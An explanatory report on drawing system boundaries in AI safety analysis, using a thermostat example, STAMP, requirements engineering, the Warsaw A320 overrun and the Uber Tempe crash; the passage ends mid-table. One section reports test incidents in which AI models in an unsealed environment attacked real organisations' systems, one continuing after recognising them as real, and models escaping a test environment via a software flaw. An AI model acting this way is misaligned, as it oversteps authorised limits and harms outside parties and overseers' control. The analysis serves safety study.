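# System boundaries in AI safety analysis: the machine, its organisation and its environment

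## What is a system boundary, and why does a safety analysis need one?

A safety analysis is a study of how something that people build or run could cause harm, and what would prevent it. Before the study can start, somebody has to decide what counts as the system. The system boundary separates what the analysts model from what they treat as given. In AI safety, one analyst may study a trained model by itself, another may include the people and computers it acts on, and a third may add the company that deploys it. They can reach different conclusions about the same model without any of them making a mistake.

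Most of the vocabulary comes from systems engineering, which developed after the Second World War, when missile and early-warning projects became too complex for informal design. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a system as a set of components that act together towards a common goal. It stresses that a system is an abstraction, a viewer's model of the physical world. For example, an airline may view an airport as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while a shopkeeper views it as shops and customers, and both views are valid.

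They use "environment" to mean whatever lies outside the boundary and can affect the system, so the word's meaning changes whenever the boundary moves. Fixed meanings are easier to work with, so this report uses these. The machine is the engineered thing under study. The organisation is the people, rules and procedures that build, run and oversee it. The environment is everything else that affects the machine or is affected by it.

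### A thermostat in a managed building

Leveson and Thomas explain control with a room thermostat, and the same example can illustrate most of the other concepts if we add some details. In this version, the thermostat is on the wall of a rented room, in a building that a management company looks after. The machine is the thermostat, with its temperature sensor and the heater it switches. The environment is the air in the room, the window, the weather and the tenant. The organisation is the company, including its manager, maintenance staff and process for handling complaints.

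A thermostat's sensor measures the air temperature. If the reading is below the target, say 20 degrees Celsius, the thermostat switches the heater on, the air warms up, and the sensor measures again. This is a control loop, in which a controller acts on a process, receives information about the result (feedback), and acts again. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) lists four things a controller needs to control any process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The thermostat's model is only the assumption that the air at the sensor is about as warm as the air in the rest of the room.

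Half of this loop runs outside the machine, where the heater warms the room and so changes the temperature reading. This is the simplest case of feedback through the environment, in which the machine changes its surroundings and the change affects what the machine later receives or does. People can become part of the loop too. If the tenant finds the room stuffy and opens the window, the reading falls, the heater runs longer, and the tenant has another reason to leave the window open.

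Suppose the tenant is old and frail, and a cold room could make them seriously ill. The illness would be a loss, an outcome that the people concerned regard as unacceptable. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when it meets a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. A room at 12 degrees is a hazard, but whether the tenant falls ill also depends on how long they stay in and how many blankets they own. In Leveson's own example, a chemical plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release of chemicals, and whether anyone gets hurt depends partly on the wind. Her definition also excludes states that a system must be in to do its job. An aircraft could crash whenever it is in the air, but calling flight a hazard is useless because no designer can remove it. Designers can work on the hazard of two aircraft flying closer together than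 the minimum separation.

One winter evening the tenant moves a reading lamp to the shelf under the thermostat. Warm air from the lamp keeps the sensor reading at 20 degrees, so the heater stays off and the room cools to 12. No part has broken, but an environment assumption no longer holds. An environment assumption is a claim about the surroundings that must be true for the machine to be safe. Here the assumption was that no other heat source sits next to the sensor, and quite possibly nobody ever wrote it down.

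### Three boundaries round the same room

| Boundary | What analysts model | What they treat as given |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Sensor, control program, heater | Whatever reaches the sensor, and where the heat goes |
| Machine and environment | The machine, plus the air, lamp, window, weather and tenant | The target temperature, the place where the installer put the thermostat, the handling of complaints |
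| Machine with organisation and environment | All of that, plus the manager, the installer, the maintenance budget and the complaints procedure | Housing law, fuel prices |

Analysts who study only the machine will check that the heater comes on below 20 degrees and goes off above it, and they will find that it does. They cannot state the hazard, a cold room, because their model doesn't include the room. The closest condition they can state is "heater off while the reading is below target", which never happened. Leveson makes the general point that where the boundary is drawn determines which conditions belong to the hazard and which belong to the environment.

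If the boundary includes the environment, an analyst can trace the path from the lamp through the air to the sensor and back to the cold room. This makes remedies easier to see, such as moving the thermostat or fitting a second sensor on the far wall.

If we include the organisation in the system, we can ask why the room stayed cold for a week. Suppose the manager monitors the building on a screen that shows the thermostats' readings. When the tenant rings to complain, the manager sees 20 degrees on the screen and closes the complaint. The manager is also a controller, with a goal, a means of action and a source of feedback, but the feedback comes from the same misleading sensor. Adding a second sensor to help the heater would help the manager only if the screen also showed its reading.

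Even the widest of these boundaries leaves something out. How wide to draw the boundary is a practical decision, and Leveson's working rule is to include the conditions that the designers have some control over.

### Why a reliable part can still do harm

A system can be unsafe even when every part works, as Leveson argues through much of her book. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

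The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, followed the same pattern. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal for the legs. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, to distinguish it from accidents in which a component fails.

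Leveson and Thomas give a more everyday example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Every parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The device worked as designed and disabled the rental cars one after another, and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

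Unreliable behaviour can also be safe. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a written procedure that would have been dangerous in the circumstances. Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

Analysts can measure a valve's reliability fairly well on a test bench, although Leveson grants that heat or magnetic interference may affect it. They cannot measure its safety this way, because whether a valve is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson's clearest example is an automatic door. In a building, the door should open whenever someone requests it, because there might be a fire. On a train, the same door must stay shut while the train is moving. In both cases, the people who could be hurt and the conditions that determine whether they will be are outside the door.

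Safety in this sense is an emergent property, which means it belongs to the whole and arises from how the parts interact. Emergent behaviour, such as that of a heater working against an open window, arises in the same way, so nobody finds it by studying the parts separately. Engineers traditionally take a thing apart, study the pieces and add up the results. This works for many purposes, such as finding a machine's weight. But according to Leveson and Thomas, it works only if the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as together, analysts can examine their interactions in pairs, and no feedback loops connect them, a condition that even a heated room fails to meet.

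### Is safety ever a property of the model?

The best-known version of this argument for AI is a short essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) contend that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. In phishing, for example, an attacker emails someone a harmful link or attachment, but the text of the email is ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The model that writes this text never receives the attachment or the linked page. A developer who wanted to be sure that a model could not write phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails at all. As with the lamp, the fact that matters lies outside what reaches the machine.

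The essay's argument is narrower than its title. It is mainly about misuse, and its authors think it applies "less strongly" to accidents, bias and other failures. They name two kinds of output that are a problem however they are used: child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example because consent cannot be determined from a request to the model. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objects to blanket statements on either side and holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. That seems right, and the original essay already concedes much of it in its exceptions.

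The phishing case also needs care because it depends on the model receiving little information. In early 2024, a model typically received a request in a chat window. An AI agent that writes the email and builds the fake login page has the malicious page in its context, and its developer could train it to refuse. An attacker can respond by splitting the job between several accounts, so the difficulty remains. But how much safety a developer can build into a model depends partly on how much information the model receives about its surroundings, which varies between deployments.

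### An AI system as controller and as controlled process

The thermostat controls the room and is controlled by the management company. An AI can also have both roles. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes an AI as a component that either controls certain processes or people or is controlled by them, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that it may do both in one system.

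Suppose the management company replaces its thermostats with an AI agent that reads the tenants' messages, sets the temperatures and orders repairs. One loop runs down from the agent through the heating and the tenants. Another runs up to the company, which chooses the model, writes its instructions, reads its logs and can switch it off. Barrett and colleagues mention further loops above that one, involving executives, regulators and the legal system. They also distinguish control of the AI itself from control of a larger system that contains an AI. A company can be good at one and bad at the other if, for example, it can stop the agent at any moment but doesn't know that a tenant is freezing.

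An AI agent differs from a thermostat in that its two loops share parts. The company learns about the rooms largely from the agent's reports, so the agent supplies the feedback that the company, as its controller, uses to judge it. Barrett and colleagues observe that an AI inside the controlled process can substantially affect how the rest of the loop works, including the sensors and the human controller. They add that the system can end up in a hazardous state even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

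### What different writers call these things

The wider boundaries have no standard names, and the same phrase can cover very different amounts of the world. "AI system" is the worst example. Rismani and colleagues use the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This definition covers the machine alone. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a sociotechnical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together, which is close to the machine with its organisation and environment.

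The phrases "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" differ in a similar way. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) connect "safe AI" with attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy, which consider only the machine. They argue for "safe use of AI", which covers the deployed system and the context of its application.

"System in context" is a looser term, because the context has no fixed limit. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, divides the context of an AI into five layers. Other software and hardware devices, such as a hospital scanner, are part of the machine if the AI acts through them. The broader physical surroundings are part of the environment. The human layer must be split, because a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis for the hospital is part of the organisation and the patient is not. The last layer is socio-political. Habli's example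 is a service that relies on technology to make up for a staff shortage, which concerns both the organisation and the society that funds it.

The term "safety control structure" describes the organisation as a stack of control loops above the machine. It comes from STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures to enforce constraints on behaviour. Dobbe uses it specifically for the institutional side of an AI system.

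## What comes into view when the environment is inside the boundary?

Nobody wrote down the assumption that the shelf under the thermostat would stay free of lamps. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a program has to achieve, has a method for recording such assumptions. Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the method in the 1990s.

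Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, avoid the word "system", which they consider too ambiguous, and write about "the machine" and "the environment" instead. Their environment includes the people who run the machine, so it is wider than the environment as defined above.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

In their account, a requirement is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. A specification describes how the machine must behave where it meets the world, through its sensors, switches and signals. The tenant's requirement is a warm room, whereas the thermostat's specification mentions only a reading and a switch. Facts about the environment have to connect the two. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the connection as a formula:

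E, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, S is the specification, and E is the set of environment assumptions, which must hold however the machine behaves. The sign ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts E and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment. If engineers need another fact to complete the deduction, E is missing an assumption.

Jackson's main example is a lift. The requirement is that the car should stop at the floor where somebody pressed the button. The control program has no direct information about the car's position, but it can switch the motor on and off, and it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor. That sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off, so the program can start the motor, wait for the sensor to come on and then stop the motor,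 and the car will halt 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear in the machinery lets the car coast for 14 inches, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly six inches above the floor and passengers can trip on the step.

Some requirements are impossible for any program to meet. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. In an ordinary lift, the program receives button presses but not who made them, so meeting this requirement would mean changing the lift itself. The phishing argument in the previous section has the same structure, since no specification of a model's behaviour can supply facts that never reach the model.

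A loosely worded assumption can be as dangerous as a missing one, so Jackson wants each basic term to have a rule for recognising what it refers to. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The operators needed to know the valve's position, but the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it.

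### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 carrying 70 people, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died.

An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, reverse thrust from the engines, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using reverse thrust or ground spoilers in mid-air could cause a crash, so the A320 blocks both until its sensors indicate that it has landed. According to the official Polish accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), reverse thrust required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The spoilers required either the same compression or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both gears. The crew could not override these conditions.

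Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, a set of course slides, apply the formula to this accident. They simplify the design by making reverse thrust depend on turning wheels. With the official report's condition for reverse thrust, the analysis looks like this:

| Term | Content | Did it hold at Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air | No, for about nine seconds |
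| S | The aircraft's control system allows reverse thrust when both shock absorbers are compressed, and only then | Yes |
| E | Both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air | No: the aircraft was on the runway with only one compressed |

The weather made E false. Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also had a strong tailwind, although the airport had reported a wind from another direction. At 50 feet, their airspeed was about 159 knots, 29 above the reference speed for the aircraft's weight. They banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right gear touched down alone, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway.

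In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) estimates that at that speed the wings still held up about 51 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. That left some 7 tonnes on the landing gear, which was not enough to compress both shock absorbers, since each takes 6.3 tonnes. Leyman also argues that the tyres skimmed over the water without spinning up, so the spoilers' alternative condition was not met either. The left shock absorber compressed nine seconds after the right one, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

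The formula identifies a false assumption but doesn't establish what caused the accident. The official report blames the crew's decisions, and adds that the braking design and gaps in the operations manual affected what they did. Leyman calculates that any one of several changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway. If the braking devices had started without the delay, the aircraft would have stopped about 2,745 metres from the threshold. Keeping to Lufthansa's limits for airspeed and tailwind would have reduced this to 2,225 metres. On those figures, speed mattered more than the braking logic, although the two are hard to separate because the speed kept the shock absorbers from compressing.

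Atlee and colleagues list three repairs for a failed deduction: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions and prove them valid, or weaken the requirement. Changing the specification could mean accepting one main gear plus the nose gear as proof of landing, which Leyman says is the rule on the Airbus A330 and A340. Leyman also heard informally that Lufthansa had advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather. That repair changes E, because with less flap the wings produce less lift and more weight rests on the wheels.

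### Ashby's argument for studying both together

The Warsaw landing also contained a loop. The spoilers could not rise until the aircraft's weight was on its wheels, but raising them would have cut the lift and put the weight there. An engineer who treats the load on the wheels as a fixed part of the environment will miss this loop, because the load depends partly on what the machine does.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had made the general argument four decades earlier in *Design for a Brain* (1952), where he asks how a nervous system can produce behaviour that keeps an animal alive. His main example is a kitten that learns to sit at a comfortable distance from a fire. He defines an organism's environment as the variables that affect the organism together with those that its behaviour affects, and he argues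 that the organism and its environment form one system.

Ashby wants a set of variables whose present values determine what happens next. A pendulum's angle is not enough, because the pendulum passes through the same angle in both directions, but its angle and velocity together are enough. A description of the kitten alone fails in the same way, because two kittens in the same bodily state will do different things a second later if one is closer to the fire. Each movement changes how much heat reaches the skin, and the heat changes the next movement, so an observer can predict the next state only from the state of the kitten and the fire together.

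Ashby considers the line between organism and environment partly arbitrary. A sculptor's chisel can count as part of the body that shapes the marble or as part of the material the nervous system has to control. He also holds that stability is a property of the combined system, since two parts that are each stable alone can be unstable when joined.

Analysts can use this to test a boundary. If the same state of the modelled system keeps leading to different results, something outside the boundary is affecting them and belongs inside. A model of a kitten by a fire needs only a few variables to pass this test, but a model of an AI agent with internet access may need more than anyone can list. Ashby's argument shows why the environment has to be in the model, but it does not guarantee that a model of manageable size exists.

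### Eight steps, five of them about the world

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have turned this concern with the environment into a routine. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reduce it to eight steps:

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the world in which the system will work. For an autopilot, this includes the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with their rates of failure.
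2. **System requirements.** They state the effects that the system should have on that world, such as keeping the aircraft within a range of altitudes.
3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set constraints and acceptable failure rates. In a civil aircraft, for instance, no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.
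5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A fire-suppression system removes one hazard and can bring others if it fails, so the work goes round again until it settles.
6. **System specification.** They describe how the system will work.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build it and show that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They set out the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to enter service.

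Design of the machine begins only at Step 6. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification (Step 7), even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, code analysis and testing. They trace all such accidents to requirements validation (Step 5), and sometimes through it to the four earlier steps or to wider organisational failures. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of such a fault.

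Bloomfield and Rushby do not list or count the accidents behind this finding, and it depends on how one classifies them. Someone who thinks the requirements should have covered a fast landing on one wheel would classify Warsaw under Step 5, although the official investigators put the crew's decisions first. The clean record of Step 7 also reflects how much aviation spends on verification, which Bloomfield and Rushby call slow and expensive, so it is not evidence that a developer could verify less and stay safe.

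Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system built on machine learning, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces a particular output. Steps 1 to 5 are also hard for developers of general-purpose models, who sell them as components for a wide range of products and cannot describe an environment that a customer has yet to choose. The same model might draft letters for a law firm, answer patients' questions and set the temperatures in our managed building, and each use has its own hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building the applications have to carry out the first five steps. They point out that in aviation the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

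A model's developer could plan for the worst case instead. Nuclear engineers do this by designing plants to withstand "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list enough of these events for AI, because they vary in so many ways. They recommend working through representative applications in detail, including everyday ones, since a minor risk may become intolerable when millions of people are exposed to it.

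### Making the environment smaller

When an environment is too varied to analyse, engineers can restrict it, for example by declaring the conditions in which the machine may operate. In automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and they might include motorways, daylight and dry weather. The engineers then have to establish E only for those conditions, but somebody has to keep the machine within them. The A320 at Warsaw had a declared tailwind limit of 10 knots but touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots. The crew did not react to the wind shown on a cockpit display.

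Another method is to mark out a region in which the system is safe and add a separate device, a guard, that acts when the system is about to leave it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a region a viability domain. Operators of a nuclear reactor can judge the state of its core from a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling it in detail. The idea is close to Ashby's "essential variables", such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for an animal to survive. A guard can be far simpler than the machine it monitors, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly. This makes guards attractive for AI, where the main component is hard to analyse.

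A guard also depends on true assumptions about the environment. The A320's block on reverse thrust guarded against using it in the air, but at Warsaw the block was active after the aircraft had touched down. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, including protection for the guards.

Both methods are much less effective when the machine is general-purpose. A developer that declared narrow operating conditions for a model would give up the breadth that customers pay for. A usage policy can forbid certain purposes, but the developer often cannot tell what a customer's purpose is. A guard on a reactor can check for an unsafe temperature, but no handful of measurements separates safe text or computer code from unsafe, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another.

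The company that deploys the model can recover some of what is lost. In the managed building, a simple program could reject any temperature setting below 17 degrees, whatever the AI agent requests. That would protect the frail tenant from a bad setting, but not from a lamp under the sensor or bad advice in the agent's messages.

### A test environment that was not sealed

Developers restrict the environment most severely when they test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the restriction failed. The company had asked its Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was reachable after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,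 the outside firm that supplied the environment. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the tests should harm nobody outside them. The models' task was to attack what they found until they had the information, and their instructions set no limits on where to look. Meeting the requirement therefore depended on the assumption that every computer the models could reach belonged to the exercise. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and Anthropic discovered them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

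The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Those models made the assumption false through their own actions, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open.

The A320's braking logic received no information that could have exposed the false assumption, but the Claude models did, and they responded in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic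 warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people intend). The false assumption explains how the models came to attack real systems. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued in some runs after identifying the systems as real, even if, as Anthropic believes, the model took them to be part of the challenge. Better behaviour by the model would have limited the harm in those runs, so the analysis should include the model as well as its surroundings.

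Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and misuse filters that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. With them off, safety depended heavily on the test environment being sealed, and neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began.

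## What does adding the organisation show?

Analysts who include only the Claude models and the computers around them in the system boundary can find the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. They have to include Anthropic and Irregular as well to ask how the two companies came to misunderstand each other about the connection.

Industrial safety researchers widened the boundary of their analysis over several decades. A group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. After studying accident records, they extended their work to the operators' displays, then to the people who planned the operators' work, then to managers, and finally to lawmakers. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) reviews this work and concludes that nobody can model the whole system by combining what each discipline knows about its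 own part. The group had often improved safety in one place, but people then adapted to the change in ways that cancelled out the improvement.

### Rasmussen's levels and pressures

In Rasmussen's model, governments pass laws at the top. Regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans. The work and its hazards are at the bottom. Information should travel back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews. Each level also responds to its own pressures, such as public opinion, the market or new technology, and the levels respond at different speeds. Technology changes faster than management, and management changes faster than legislation.

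Rasmussen treats this whole stack as a control problem. For each decision-maker, an analyst should ask what the targets are, what information comes back, and whether the person is capable of acting on it and committed to doing so. He writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and this limit also applies to the manager of our heated building.

The second half of the model explains why practice changes even when nobody decides to change it. Rules always leave people some freedom in how they do a job, which Rasmussen pictures as a space with three edges. The company goes bankrupt past one edge, the workload becomes unbearable past another, and an accident can happen past the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the edge where accidents can happen. Safety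 campaigns counteract this, but only while somebody keeps them going.

People near that edge often can't tell they are near it. Dangerous workplaces have several layers of defence, so when someone skips a check, another layer usually catches the problem and nothing happens. How close one person is to an accident therefore depends on which checks other people have skipped.

Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ferry less stable. Managers had moved it to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time, and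 none of them could see the whole situation. Rasmussen thinks that if somebody had prevented the final mistake, another would very likely have led to an accident later.

Nobody can check that claim for a single ferry. Rasmussen also picked his other cases, including the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, because they ended badly. Companies that face the same pressures and stay clear of the edge do not appear in court reports. The model also doesn't measure how far away the edge is, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a forecast.

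His preferred remedy is to show people where the edge is and let them practise near it. Adding a safety margin alone can fail because people use it up. Researchers found, for example, that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes by changing how they drove.

### STAMP, step by step

Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) offers a way to analyse particular systems in this way. It treats accidents as failures to enforce constraints, so the first step is to write the constraints down. In the building with the frail tenant, one constraint might be that no occupied room may stay below 17 degrees for more than an hour.

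The analyst then looks for every controller that helps enforce this constraint. The thermostat switches the heater on and off, the manager sends repair staff, the owners set the maintenance budget, and the city's housing inspectors can order the owners to act. Each controller constrains the one below and depends on feedback from it.

Next come the controllers' models. The thermostat's is a single assumption, while the manager has a whole set of beliefs about the rooms, the tenants and the repair staff. Accidents often occur when a controller's model no longer matches what it controls. As Dobbe explains in his summary of Leveson's work, control can then go wrong in four ways:

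- **The controller does something unsafe.** The manager lowers the target temperature to save fuel.
- **The controller fails to do something necessary.** The manager closes the tenant's complaint and sends nobody.
- **The controller acts at the wrong time.** The repair staff come after a week of frost.
- **The controller acts for too long or stops too soon.** The manager lends the tenant a portable heater and takes it back before the cold spell ends.

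Finally, the analyst asks why each action seemed reasonable at the time. Perhaps the owners never told the manager about the 17-degree limit, or the manager ordered a repair that nobody carried out. Perhaps the feedback was wrong, as it was with the lamp, or two people each thought the other was dealing with the problem. Analysts can use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, to ask such questions before anything goes wrong.

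Investigators who follow a chain of events backwards often stop at the last person who broke a rule. Rasmussen points out that they can nearly always find one, because hardly anyone follows written instructions exactly. STAMP makes it harder to stop there, but it doesn't rank the flaws it finds, so an analyst can end up with a long list of them without knowing which ones mattered.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

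The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in technologies with two properties. The first is complex interaction, where small failures combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't work out in time. The second is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop or improvise. Perrow's main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding more interactions. He also saw a dilemma for managers, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to use their judgement, whereas tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses.

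A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to escape this fate, including the crews of US Navy aircraft carriers. According to Rasmussen, the researchers joined long missions and found that the crew switched between three ways of organising itself. One followed formal rank, another was for periods when the pace of operations was high, and a third was for emergencies. In the high-tempo arrangement, people's duties overlapped heavily, which protected against mistakes. Switching in this way partly answers Perrow's dilemma, since the same crew can be centralised at one time and decentralised at another. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that rapid staff turnover helped, because it kept people learning.

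Evidence is unlikely to settle this, because Perrow's supporters can reply that a carrier with a good record has been lucky so far, and the Berkeley group's supporters can say that any organisation that has a disaster wasn't highly reliable after all. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) tried to reconcile the two theories by proposing that they seem to conflict because they describe organisations at different times. An organisation may be careful for years and then drift, under the pressures that Rasmussen describes, until its defences are too weak to stop an unforeseen combination of failures. This is plausible and gives managers something to watch for, but the three researchers concede that it does not make either theory easier to refute.

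### The last six seconds in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car's operator, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and had detailed recordings from the car's sensors and cameras. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

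| Seconds before impact | What the driving software did | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Herzberg is already in the road, about 3 metres from the central reservation |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still | |
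| 4.2 | Classifies her as a vehicle that will stay still | |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Herzberg enters that lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that will stay still | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will travel along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | |
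| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer round, and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Two features of the software explain most of the middle column. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as an object with no history of movement, although she was walking steadily across the road.

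The other feature was the one-second pause, which Uber's engineers added because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator that the pause had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking couldn't prevent the collision, so the software didn't use it even to soften the impact.

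The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track. There, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before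 hitting it.

### One crash at three boundaries

The operator was there to oversee the machine, so she belongs to the organisation. So do her managers and the officials who oversaw testing in Arizona. The NTSB's findings then divide up as follows:

| Boundary | Causes | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | The software discarded an object's history when it changed the classification. It paused before emergency braking. Volvo's braking system was off. | Keep the history. Brake at once, even if only to reduce the impact. Change the radar frequency so that both systems can run. | Sensor logs, design documents, simulations, track tests |
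| Machine and environment | The software made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A brick path on the central reservation looked like a place to walk. Herzberg crossed in front of the car, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. | Treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Replace the path with rocks and add signs. | Site survey, visibility tests, pedestrian counts, toxicology |
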